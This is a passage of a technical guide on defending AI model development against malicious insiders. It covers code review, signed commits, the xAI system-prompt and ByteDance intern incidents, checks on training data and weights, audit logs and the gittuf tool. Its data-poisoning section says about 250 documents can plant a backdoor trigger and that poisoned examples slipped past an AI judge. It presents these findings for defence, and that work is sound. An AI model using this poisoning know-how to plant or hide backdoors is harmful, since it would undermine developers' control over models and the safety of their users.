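If a malicious engineer signs a commit with her own key, the signature is evidence that she made it. She can't easily claim that a colleague typed her name into the author field. She can still claim that someone stole her key, but this is less believable if the key is on a device that she has to touch to sign and hasn't reported missing. Knowing that she would have to explain the commit may deter her, but is less likely to deter someone who is being blackmailed or plans to leave the country.

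Attributing a signed commit to a person depends on records outside Git. If a team traces a fault found in November to a filter committed in March, it needs to know who held the signing key in March, even if that person has since left and IT has wiped their device. The list of approved keys should therefore keep old entries and record when each person received and returned their key.

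## Changes to a model that do not pass through the protected branch

Review and signatures only cover changes that become commits. Someone can edit a live system prompt, add files to a dataset or interfere with a running job without touching the main branch. xAI and ByteDance have reported incidents in which someone changed or disrupted an AI system without permission.

### Unapproved prompts at xAI

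In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reverted the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should" and that he was glad the company kept its prompts open. The open prompts helped users notice the change, but only after one employee, acting alone, had made it in a live product.

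On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began replying to unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers. It didn't name anyone. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's replies are poor evidence of who edited its prompt.

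xAI did publish the prompts. It doesn't appear to have described the additional checks in public, so outsiders can't judge them. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had fed it outdated instructions for 16 hours. xAI didn't present this as an insider's work. It does show the limits of two of the remedies: a published prompt may not be everything the model receives, and a monitoring team may take most of a day to stop a fault.

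### A disputed case at ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. That October, posts on Chinese social media claimed that he had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company over $10 million. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, covered the dismissal under a headline that stated $10 million in damage as fact. ByteDance called such figures exaggerated. It also said that rumours he had sabotaged its foundation models were misleading, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*.

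ByteDance's own accusation was narrower. According to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, an internal notice alleged that the intern had tampered with code to disrupt a research project's training work because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance said that the tampering took place in June and July 2024 and did not affect official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

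The outcome became public in October 2026. A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit all his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and reported in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, but he told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted this was wrong but described it as a vigilante act. The reported ruling doesn't settle whether he altered code, because a breach of contract is compatible with either version.

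The public accounts of the two cases do not show which technical control failed. "Circumvented" could mean that someone at xAI used an administrator's bypass, edited the prompt in a live settings service, or got approval from a colleague who hadn't read the change. ByteDance's version points to a problem with permission to change shared code, and Tian's to a problem with permission to stop other people's jobs. These problems need different remedies, and a protected branch would help only with the first.

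### The routes around main

The running example shows how much such routes can matter. Suppose six of the 17 ordinary engineers can write directly to the store of training data. Together with the three administrators who can bypass review, nine people can then alter the model alone. With reviewers who catch 60% of harmful changes, the yearly chance of a successful one becomes

4.41% + 0.956 × (0.4 × 5.23% + 0.13%) = 6.5%,

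up from 4.9%. With perfect review it would be 4.5% instead of 1.8%. Better reviewers on main can't reduce the part of the risk that comes from the data store.

The table lists the main routes. Job titles and permissions vary between companies, so the second column is only a starting point for a team's own list.

| Route | Who can usually alter it | What a rule on main misses | Second check that fits |
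|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline job files and credentials | Anyone who can push a branch; repository administrators | Jobs that run from other branches | Credentials that work only for jobs on main, after a second person approves |
| Settings passed when a job starts | Anyone who can start a training job | Values that replace those in the reviewed file | Reviewed settings for any model that may reach users |
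| Training data | Data engineers, storage administrators, outside suppliers | Files kept outside Git | Two people approve each dataset version, and jobs check its hash |
| Stored checkpoints | Engineers on the training run, storage administrators | A swapped file | The pipeline signs each checkpoint and checks it before use |
| System prompt | Product and operations staff | Edits in a live settings service | The service accepts only text that two people have approved |
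| Deployment switches | Operations and on-call staff | The choice of which approved version runs | Two people approve each new combination |
| Model-hosting site | Members with write access | Files uploaded directly to the site | Only the pipeline uploads, and users check a signature |

### Jobs that run from other branches

Reviewing the pipeline's job files protects the copies on main. But engineers need to test a change to a job before they merge it, so GitHub generally runs the version of the file on the branch that triggered the job. That is harmless if the job only tests code, but it is a problem if the job also receives a credential, such as a password or token, that lets it write to the store of cleaned data or release a model.

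GitHub lets a team attach the credential to an environment, its term for a deployment target with its own rules. The team can limit the environment to jobs from the main branch, require a person to approve each job before it gets the credential, and stop whoever started the job from approving it. However, GitHub requires only one approval no matter how many reviewers the team lists, and administrators can skip these rules unless the team turns that option off.

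Anyone who can read a stored credential can also copy it and use it from a laptop. Many storage services can instead issue a temporary credential after checking which repository and branch a job comes from. This credential expires soon after the job ends, so a copy is much less useful. The storage service's own administrators may be able to give themselves access without using the code host, so changes to the service's access list should also require two people.

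### Tracing a file back to its code

Even with the right credentials in place, somebody should be able to check where a finished file came from. Build provenance is a signed statement, or attestation, that records how a pipeline produced a file. For the cleaned dataset, it would list the commit containing the filter and the hashes of the raw data and the cleaned dataset.

Before a training run, a program can use this record in three steps:

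1. It checks that the signature belongs to the company's pipeline.
2. It checks that the named commit is on main, and so has passed review.
3. It computes the hash of the dataset now in storage and compares it with the recorded one.

A dataset that an engineer made on her own machine would fail the first step, and one that someone altered after the filter ran would fail the third.

SLSA grades build provenance by how hard it is to forge. Its first build level requires only that the provenance exists. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the signing key to be kept away from the build steps that engineers write. Insider risk is the reason to want the third level, because an engineer who could read the key from her own build job could sign a false record.

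Provenance also makes differences between the repository and the released product easier to find. The backdoor discovered in the compression tool xz in 2024 depended on a script that was in the release files but missing from the Git repository. Provenance wouldn't help if the filter on main were harmful, since the record would correctly link the bad data to an approved commit.

### Settings chosen at launch

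A training job usually takes its settings from a file in Git, but many training programs let whoever starts the job override some of them. The reviewed file may set the data filter's threshold at 0.30 while the job runs with 0.03. Everything on main is still correct, approved and signed, but anyone who reads it later will be wrong about which data the model was trained on.

The program that starts jobs can let an engineer freely choose the number of machines, which mostly affects speed. The location of the data, the filter's thresholds and the starting checkpoint all affect what the model learns. For any run whose weights may reach users, the program should take these three settings from a commit on main and save the complete list of settings that the job actually used.

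Requiring a colleague's approval for every job would be a mistake, because researchers try new settings all day and would soon find a way around the rule. The team can instead let experiments run without review and have the deployment system refuse their checkpoints. If an experiment turns out well, the team repeats it from reviewed settings. If repeating it would cost too much, a second person can compare the saved settings with the code before anyone uses the weights.

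Engineers on a shared cluster should be able to stop only their own jobs, and should ask a duty manager about anyone else's. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks that only slow down AI development quite plausible, though they leave them outside their study. A published rule about who gets machines first might also have helped at ByteDance, where both versions of events involve a quarrel over computing power.

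### Training data and the 250 documents

Access to training data deserves tighter control than the volume of data suggests, because a few documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch on text that included such documents. About 250 were enough for every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

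This result suggests that an attacker can succeed without controlling a set percentage of the data, so larger datasets are not necessarily safer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the planted text made up only one or two of every million tokens (words or parts of words).

The main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input, which is easier to teach than, say, writing subtly insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne take the finding to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. They may be right, but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the largest models have far more.

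The finding means that a team setting access rights should consider the number of documents an engineer can add or change, rather than their percentage of the dataset. Suppose a dataset holds a billion documents and an engineer may add to one collection of 10,000. She controls only 0.001% of the data, but her collection is 40 times the size of the 250 documents that sufficed in the experiment. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random from the full dataset would have only about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of 250 bad ones.

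Filters make an attack harder for outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant a thousand times as much to get the same amount through, or about 250,000 documents. If it removes 99%, the attacker needs about 25,000. Both are tiny shares of the data, and real filters also remove good text, so a company can't make them stricter without losing more of it.

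An insider who can add documents after the filter has run still needs to add only 250. Far fewer people should therefore be able to write to the filtered dataset than to the raw one. The same restriction should apply to the smaller datasets that developers use late in training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet these datasets less carefully than text from the web.

Later research gives more reason to control who writes the data instead of relying on someone to spot bad text. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues. An AI judge failed to filter out the attack's poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. Banerjee and Aarne also describe work by Betley and colleagues in which models learned a backdoor by generalising, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour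 appeared in the training data. A human reviewer who read every line of such a dataset could reasonably approve it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend using storage that lets people add files but never overwrite them, requiring more than one person to approve changes to a dataset, and regularly checking its hashes. The team of 20 could keep a list of approved files and their hashes in Git. The list is short text, so it can go through an ordinary pull request, and a training job can reject any file that isn't on it. The reviewer should ask where each new file came from, because a matching hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since its hash was recorded.

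A record of where data came from helps after an incident. Banerjee and Aarne would store the address and collection time of each web page, and the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text. They would also log every filter and transformation applied to the data. If the team later distrusts a supplier or an engineer, it can find everything that came from them and see which models used it.

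The filter also needs monitoring. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples that a working filter should catch. If one gets through, somebody may have weakened or replaced the filter, and the team has to remove the sample. They also suggest dividing the filters among several teams so that no insider understands all of them, but concede that this slows the work and leaves a few people with unusual knowledge. A company with hundreds of engineers might accept these drawbacks, but dividing the filters within a team of 20 would probably leave some with nobody qualified to review them.

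### Weights that keep changing

For finished weights, the team can record the hash of the checkpoint it has approved and compare any other copy with it.

This doesn't work for weights still in training, because every step is supposed to change them. A run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 different sets of weights, and nobody knows the correct hash of any of them in advance. Repeating the run normally doesn't reveal the correct hashes either, because thousands of processors may add numbers in a slightly different order the second time. The rounding then differs, and the small differences grow as training continues.

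One response is to keep a much fuller record of the run. Banerjee and Aarne list what the record might contain for each step, including the weights before and after, the data used and the random seeds, and they expect storing it to be a serious problem. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 200 gigabytes, so a copy for each of 100,000 steps would fill 20 petabytes. A copy every 1,000 steps would need only 20 terabytes, and the team could still record the small items, such as the seeds and the list of data, for every step.

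Signatures protect a model's saved checkpoints. When the training service saves a checkpoint, it computes the file's hash and signs it together with the step number, the commit and the hash of the previous checkpoint. Long runs often stop because a machine fails, and the service then has to load the latest checkpoint. If someone has swapped that file, the signature no longer matches and the service does not resume the run.

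The signatures don't show what happened during the 1,000 steps between two checkpoints. If companies could make training exactly repeatable, which Banerjee and Aarne consider a promising direction for research, an auditor could repeat the steps from one signed checkpoint and check the result against the next. Repeating 10 of the run's 100 intervals at random would take a tenth of the run's compute. If only one interval had been altered, the sample would have a 10% chance of including it. That is a weak test for one run, though it might still worry an insider who knew about it.

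Teams can use an existing format to sign finished models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the signature covers the configuration files as well as the weights.

As with commits, an insider with a valid key could sign something harmful, so the pipeline, rather than any engineer, should hold the key. Someone who has looked at the test results should decide separately whether to approve the signed model for deployment.

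### Comparing what runs with what was approved

A correctly signed checkpoint offers no protection if the server loads different weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the weights in use match an approved hash. The team has to decide which hash to approve, because engineers often convert weights to a less precise format so that the model runs faster, or split them across machines, and either step produces new files with new hashes. These steps should run in the pipeline with their own provenance, and the team should test and approve the resulting files. If the server also loads small add-on weights that adjust the model's behaviour, the approval has to cover those too.

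Someone also has to compute the hash honestly. If the server reports its own hash, an administrator could change the program to report the approved value while running different weights. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have hardware enforce the check, which would put it outside the administrator's control. Until that is practical, a team can have a separate group run the comparison with read-only access to the server's files.

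A system prompt is small enough to compare in full with its approved text, but the copy in Git may be incomplete because the final prompt may combine those standing instructions with text from a settings service, a date and material from another program. The July 2025 fault at xAI arose in code upstream of the bot. The team should therefore record the instructions at the last point before they enter the model, with users' messages and private data removed, and compare them with the approved text. If the two differ, the system can return to the last approved version and alert somebody.

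Publishing the prompt, as xAI did, lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but only if they look and the company has published the version that contains it. To stop an unapproved edit, a company has to enforce approval in the service that supplies the live prompt, because a rule on the Git repository protects only the copy stored there and doesn't prevent staff from editing the live text directly if the service allows it.

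Deployment switches are settings that control which model, prompt or safety filter is active, and for which users. They are useful because staff can change them within seconds without releasing new code, but they also let one person choose a bad combination of approved parts. Integrity checks on each part can miss this, because an old checkpoint with a known fault still matches its hash and a switched-off safety filter hasn't been altered. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. The trigger might be an odd but harmless-looking phrase, so someone reviewing only the prompt might approve it.

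Two people should therefore approve the whole combination. A short release record could contain the hash of the weights, the full prompt, the commit of the serving code, the position of every switch that affects answers, and the test results for that combination. This goes slightly beyond Banerjee and Aarne's proposal for approval by several parties, an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and a log of the approvers, the tests and the model's intended behaviour.

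In an emergency, one person should still be able to turn the model off or, as in the team of three, go back to an approved version. That version should be the previous combination, since an insider who could choose any earlier one could bring back a version that the team withdrew because of a fault. The team can prevent this by removing withdrawn combinations from the permitted list.

### Google's check before a program starts

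Google has used a deployment check of this kind, called Binary Authorization for Borg, for its ordinary software. It controls which programs may run on Borg, the system that starts and manages programs across Google's data centres. Google describes the check as a way to reduce insider risk, particularly from programs that can reach users' data.

A service's owners write a policy for it, which might require that the program's code has passed review and that Google's build system built the program from that code. When someone asks Borg to start the program, a check compares the program's build record with the policy. A program that an engineer built on her own machine has no suitable record, so Borg can refuse to run it even if she has permission to start programs. Google can apply similar requirements to a program's configuration.

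The owners can also set the check to report violations without blocking them. This is a sensible way to begin because it shows which legitimate work a strict policy would interrupt, but an insider can still start an unreviewed program in the meantime. Under a strict policy, an engineer can override the check in an emergency. The override leaves a record for others to investigate, so the exception is controlled as long as someone reads the record.

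An AI company could extend the same idea to weights by configuring the serving system to load a model only if it has an approved release record. The comparison with software works less well at the training step, because a build record ties a program closely to its reviewed code, while a model also depends on data that no reviewer has read in full. The deployment check can prove that the approved training job produced the weights, but the company still has to rely on its data controls and tests to decide whether they are safe.

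Anyone who can edit the deployment policy, or the program that enforces it, can get any change released. Both need the same protection as the branch rules, preferably managed by different people. If the three repository administrators also ran the deployment check, one of them could bypass review on main and then approve the result for release.

### Model-hosting sites

A company that publishes its weights usually uploads them to a hosting site, the best known being Hugging Face. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git-based repository with commits, branches and pull requests, but it does not necessarily have GitHub's protections.

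Hugging Face's documentation in 2025 listed four roles for members of an organisation. The read role lets a member see the organisation's repositories. The contributor role also lets them create repositories and change the ones they create, but not other people's. The write role lets them change every repository in the organisation, and the admin role also lets them manage members and settings. Paid plans let an organisation restrict members to chosen groups of repositories.

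Hugging Face doesn't appear to offer an equivalent of GitHub's protected branches. Anyone can propose a change through a pull request, but a member with Write access can also upload new weights straight to main, apparently without needing a second person's approval. If all 20 members of the team had Write access, each could replace the public copy of the model alone, however strict the rules were on the company's own code host.

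The company can add the missing check itself by giving staff the Read role and letting only its release pipeline upload files, after two people have approved the release. The pipeline's credential should work only for that repository. An Admin could still get around this, so the team should keep Admin accounts out of daily use, as with owner accounts on GitHub. A program run by another group can compare the public files' hashes with the approved ones every hour and raise an alarm if they differ.

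People who download the model can also protect themselves by checking the publisher's signature before they load anything and by requesting a particular commit by its full identifier. The commit identifier keeps giving them the same files, while the weights on main may change between downloads. They should get the public key or the expected signer's name from somewhere other than the model's page, since anyone who can replace the weights there can probably edit the page as well.

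## Logs and policies that no single administrator can rewrite

Requiring a second person for privileged access makes it harder for one administrator to suspend a rule, but it can fail, and many teams don't require it. In either case, colleagues need a record of what the administrator did, kept where she can't edit it.

### What a code host records

GitHub keeps an audit log of changes to an organisation's settings and access. The table, based on GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, shows some of the entries that matter most for the main branch.

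| Event | Details the entry can include |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits a ruleset | Its enforcement status before and after, the rules added or removed, and changes to the bypass list |
| Somebody deletes a ruleset | Its name, its rules and its bypass list |
| An administrator overrides older branch protection | The branch, its state before and after, and the reasons |
| Somebody changes how many approvals older branch protection requires | The number required |
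| GitHub rejects an update to a protected branch | The branch and the reasons |

The entries about bypass lists are especially useful because downloaded copies of a ruleset leave the list out. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, each entry also gives the person's account, the time and the country, and can include the IP address. An unfamiliar country suggests a stolen account, while the administrator's usual address suggests, but doesn't prove, that she acted herself.

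If one of the three administrators turns off the review rule for ten minutes and merges her own data filter, the log will contain one edit that turns the ruleset off and another that turns it back on. Either edit could be routine maintenance, but when a merge falls between them, someone should ask about them. A program can look for that pattern, or notify the whole team whenever anyone edits the rules for the main branch. Most teams rarely change those rules, so people are likely to read the message.

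GitHub keeps most audit log events for 180 days, but it keeps Git events, such as pushes, for only seven. Someone who reviews the log once a month therefore can't see the pushes from about 23 of the last 30 days. The commits are still in the repository, but the log no longer shows which account pushed them.

When a company runs GitHub's software on its own servers, the enterprise's owners choose how long to keep the audit log, and the software permanently deletes anything older, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*. The log records pushes only if the owners turn that on. An owner who misbehaves can therefore also decide how long the evidence is kept.

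### Copying the log to other hands

GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that an enterprise owner can have GitHub continuously copy audit log events to storage elsewhere, where the company can keep them for as long as it likes. The company should set this up early, because the stream includes only events that happen after streaming starts.

The copy of the log protects against an administrator only if other people run the storage. With Amazon's storage service, GitHub is set up with permission to write files but not to read or delete them, so someone who steals GitHub's credential can't simply delete old entries. They might still be able to overwrite a file by writing another with the same name, so the storage should keep old versions and refuse deletions for a fixed period. Its administrators could come from the company's security group, as long as none of them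 is an owner of the GitHub enterprise.

Any enterprise owner can also pause or delete the stream. After a pause of up to seven days, GitHub sends the events that the storage missed. A longer pause loses events more than a week old, and after three weeks or more the stream restarts without sending any missed events. GitHub checks each stream daily, but it emails warnings about a faulty setup to the enterprise owners, who may include the person responsible. The group that runs the storage should therefore have its own alarm that goes off if no events arrive for an hour. A scheduled job that makes a harmless logged change every half hour would prevent false alarms on quiet nights.

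A team without an enterprise account can use webhooks to have GitHub notify another server of certain events. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the team of three, could ask their outside adviser to run that server.

### Nickolas Sharp and Ubiquiti

In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a maker of wireless equipment, used his administrative access to download gigabytes of his employer's confidential data. To hide this, he changed how long the company's systems kept their logs and renamed session files so that his coworkers would appear responsible. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gave this account in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023). The office doesn't name the company, but Kovacs, writing for SecurityWeek, identifies it as Ubiquiti.

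Sharp then joined the team repairing the damage. In January 2021, while on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note asking for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower, which led to news stories blaming an outside hacker. The company's share price fell by about 20%, reducing its market value by more than $4 billion. He pleaded guilty in 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI.

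Evidence outside the company's systems seems to have helped expose Sharp. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021), an earlier release by the same office, alleges that he masked his home internet address with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another address, until an internet outage at his home revealed it during the download. The release also mentions records showing that he bought the VPN service about six months before the theft. As the company's administrator for Amazon's cloud, Sharp could change its log settings but not those purchase records.

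The documents describe stolen data, not altered code, but an insider who tampered with a model would have the same reasons to shorten log retention and blame a colleague. A company can make this harder by having someone other than the cloud administrator decide how long to keep logs. It should also keep people whose access could have caused an incident out of the investigation until they have been cleared. This is difficult in a small company, where the suspect may be the only person who understands the system. In that case, the suspect can answer questions while an outsider examines the logs.

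### A lapse that outsiders can see

Customers who receive the code usually can't read the company's audit logs, and neither can a program that is about to start a training run. SLSA's Source Track therefore requires the code host, from Level 2 up, to issue source provenance, an attestation of how and when a revision reached a protected branch and who contributed to it. The host must create the attestation at the time the branch changes and make it available to anyone who may read the revision. From Level 3, a company must also be able to show which rules the host enforced.

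SLSA uses the term control continuity for the unbroken enforcement of a rule. Each claim that a rule was in force has a starting revision. Suppose the team turns on required review in January, and revision 100 is the first one merged under it. In March an administrator turns the rule off, merges revision 180 and turns the rule back on. The claim now has to start from revision 181 instead of revision 100. Anyone who saw the earlier starting point can notice the change, even though the settings look the same as before.

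A restarted claim covers the branch only from its new starting revision onwards. Revision 181 could qualify for Level 4 again while still containing the unreviewed filter from revision 180, and a customer who checked only the current level would miss the filter. The team should review everything merged during the lapse before it restarts the claim, and a training job should not start if the claim's starting revision has changed without two people's approval.

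SLSA allows one exception to continuity, for content an organisation has to remove for legal or privacy reasons. The organisation must document the process and should log each removal, though it may keep that log private. An insider could falsely claim a privacy reason to hide a lapse, so the second person who approves a removal should look at the content first.

The host issues source provenance, so a repository administrator can't simply rewrite it, but someone who controls the host could issue a false attestation. SLSA mentions gittuf as one way to manage developers' keys and protect branches, and gittuf was designed to reduce the need to trust the host.

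### How gittuf divides control over policy

gittuf is an open-source tool that adds signed rules and a signed log to an ordinary Git repository. Yelgundhalli and colleagues designed it so that anyone who can read the repository can check whether each change followed the rules. The rules and the log have their own place in the repository, apart from the normal branches, so a team can keep using GitHub.

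gittuf's top-level policy file, the root of trust, lists the owners' keys and the number of owners who must sign any new version. With three owners and a threshold of two, one owner can't replace the file alone, because the new version needs signatures from two of the keys listed in the old one. The first version has no earlier one to check it against, so a new engineer should get the owners' keys in person when she joins instead of accepting whatever the host first sends her.

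Below the root of trust, rule files set out who may change which branches and folders. The team of 20 might use these rules:

| What the rule protects | Who may sign | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | 3 owners | 2 |
| Main rule file | The same 3 owners, with different keys | 2 |
| The main branch | All 20 engineers | 2 |
| The data filter's folder | 4 data engineers | 2 |
| The website's folder | The website lead, and anyone she adds | 1 |

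The last row uses what gittuf calls a delegation. The website lead can let a new colleague change the website's files without asking the owners, but she can't give anyone access to the data filter or weaken the rule for main. Yelgundhalli and colleagues ran a scripted test in which a developer trusted only with the main branch tried to give a second developer rights over another branch. gittuf warned that the second developer was not trusted there.

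One person can hold a separate key for each role. An owner who also writes code can sign commits with an everyday key and keep her policy key locked away. Like separate accounts, this helps against thieves but doesn't restrain an owner who decides to misuse both keys. The threshold restrains her because it still requires a second owner.

A higher threshold makes a takeover less likely but raises the chance that the owners can't act when they need to. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which each person has a 0.5% yearly chance of turning bad and is unreachable 10% of the time.

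| Threshold rule | Yearly chance that enough owners are bad | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0075% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00001% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0001% | 0.9% |

A three-of-five rule does better than a two-of-three rule on both counts, but the company has to find two more trustworthy people and protect their keys. The smallest percentages are unreliable because they again depend on the assumption that people turn malicious independently of one another.

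### The signed log and the approvals

Because Git doesn't sign branch pointers, gittuf records changes to them in a reference state log, an idea that Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed in 2016. When an engineer pushes to main, her copy of gittuf adds an entry that names the branch and the new commit, and signs it with her key. The entries form a chain of hashes, so anyone with an earlier copy of the log can tell if someone has removed or reordered them. gittuf also logs policy changes and code approvals.

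The order of entries also helps when a key is stolen. A thief can put a false date on a commit but can't insert a log entry earlier than the ones colleagues already have. Once the owners remove the key from the policy, gittuf rejects anything signed with it afterwards, while the engineer's older work remains valid. The team still has to recheck what the thief signed before the key was removed.

To approve a change, a reviewer signs an approval attestation containing three things:

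- The name of the branch, so that nobody can use an approval for an experimental branch on main.
- The branch's current commit, so that nobody can reuse an old approval to take the branch back to an earlier state.
- A hash of all the files as they should be after the change, so that the approval covers only that content.

gittuf uses a hash of the files because the reviewer can compute it before the merge. The merge commit's own identifier depends partly on when someone creates it, so nobody knows it in advance.

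### One policy change and one push

Suppose one of the three owners wants to lower the requirement for main from two signatures to one, without asking the others.

1. She edits the main rule file and signs it with her policy key.
2. She pushes it to GitHub, which accepts it because her account can write to the repository.
3. A colleague's copy of gittuf downloads the new policy and checks it against the previous one, which requires signatures from two owners.
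4. gittuf finds only one valid signature, so verification fails and the colleague learns of the attempt.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues scripted a similar attempt by one of two developers who had to agree on policy changes, and verification failed.

Suppose an engineer pushes a harmful data filter straight to main while GitHub's review rule is off. The log has reached entry 40, and every entry so far is valid.

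1. Her push adds entry 41, signed with her own key.
2. Another engineer, who hasn't run a check, pushes an approved bug fix on top of it, which adds entry 42.
3. A third engineer downloads the changes. Her copy of gittuf looks up the policy that applied at entry 41, which requires two people, and finds the author's signature but no approval.
4. She starts gittuf's recovery procedure. Entry 43 revokes entries 41 and 42, and entry 44 moves main to a new commit with the same files as at entry 40.
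5. The second engineer applies the bug fix again.

gittuf revokes the bug fix as well because it was built on unapproved code, which could have misled its reviewer. It also makes a new commit instead of moving main back to the old one, so that every engineer's copy has an update to fetch. Anyone who can push may carry out the repair, even the person who caused the violation. That seems acceptable because the repair should only restore the last valid files, and colleagues can check that it did.

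gittuf also makes it harder for the host itself to cheat. If the host dropped an engineer's push, her copy of the log would no longer match the host's. The host could still show everyone an old version of the repository. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this attack out of their study because developers talk to each other and would soon notice. An automatic training job could start from the old version overnight, before anyone did, so it is still worth having a second person check the commit's identifier before an expensive run.

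### What the evaluation shows

For a February 2025 paper at the NDSS security conference, Yelgundhalli and colleagues chose seven past attacks from a catalogue kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, leaving out attacks that only stole code. They concluded that gittuf could protect against all seven.

| Target | How the attacker got in, according to the paper | How gittuf could have helped |
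|---|---|---|
| Juniper's firewall software | Got into the server that held the code | Developers' own checks would not have depended on the server |
| The Free Software Foundation's website | Used a database flaw to reach the repository | The publishing job could have checked the change and stopped |
| PHP | Broke into the server | The attacker would also have needed developers' keys |
| Linux | Pushed to a secondary copy of the code | The secondary copy could have refused unverified changes |
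| Top.gg, a site for Discord bots | Took over a contributor's GitHub account | The account alone would not have provided a signing key |
| Gentoo | Used an administrator's password | Policy changes could have required several administrators |
| Ruby on Rails | Used a flaw in GitHub | Developers could have checked the change independently |

The designers reached this result by reasoning rather than by a field trial, and they assumed that the projects would have used gittuf properly and that somebody would have run the checks. The paper's account of PHP also follows an explanation that the project later withdrew, though the argument about signing keys applies equally to stolen passwords. More importantly, none of the seven attacks, as described, involved an insider with a valid key whose colleague had approved the change, so the result is little evidence of how often gittuf would stop insiders.

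The researchers measured gittuf's performance by adding it to copies of two busy repositories, those of Git and of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Storage grew by between 0.70% and 3.62%. The largest increase was for Git's compressed repository, which grew from 273 to 283 mebibytes (about a million bytes each). The table shows how long verification took.

| Pushes checked | Git, branch and tag rules | Kubernetes, branch rule only | Kubernetes, branch and file rules |
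|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 100 | 0.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.5 seconds | 22 seconds | 413 seconds |

File rules take longer to check because gittuf has to work out which files each commit changed. The average time per push for Kubernetes was 0.29 to 0.59 seconds with file rules and 0.022 to 0.095 seconds without them. The Kubernetes test used 30 file rules covering almost 12,000 files, and more than 2,400 keys, so a team of 20 would probably wait less. Even a seven-minute check of 1,000 pushes is a negligible delay before a training run that lasts weeks.

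### Adoption by 2026

In early 2025, Yelgundhalli and colleagues reported that some open-source projects were using gittuf, including gittuf itself, and that Bloomberg was testing it with an on-premises code host. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which supports the project, promoted it from "sandbox" to "incubating" status. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) adds that gittuf had reached beta and that the paper had won an award at NDSS.

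Version 0.11.0 of gittuf added an automated job to verify a repository's policy, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gittuf*. By June 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had packaged version 0.14.1 (Debian, 2026). A version number below 1.0 usually means that developers still expect to make significant changes. Bloomberg doesn't appear to have published results from its test, and none of these accounts mentions an AI developer using gittuf.

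All 20 engineers would need to use gittuf, because a push made without it adds no entry to the log. Someone could move a branch's pointer without it showing in the log until a colleague with gittuf next pushes to that branch. GitHub's merge button is also a problem, because GitHub makes the merge without the engineer's key. The team would have to merge from its own machines or trust another program to record what happened on the website. Anyone who controlled that program might be able to fake approvals, so it would need the same protection as the policy.

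### What gittuf can't prevent

Enough owners acting together can still weaken the policy. If two of the three lower the requirement for the main branch to one signature, gittuf treats the change as valid. Everyone can see the change, and the root key holders can undo it if enough of them are honest. In the team's table, however, the same three people hold the root keys and the keys for the main rule file, so a corrupt pair would control both. If different people held the root keys, they could still undo the change.

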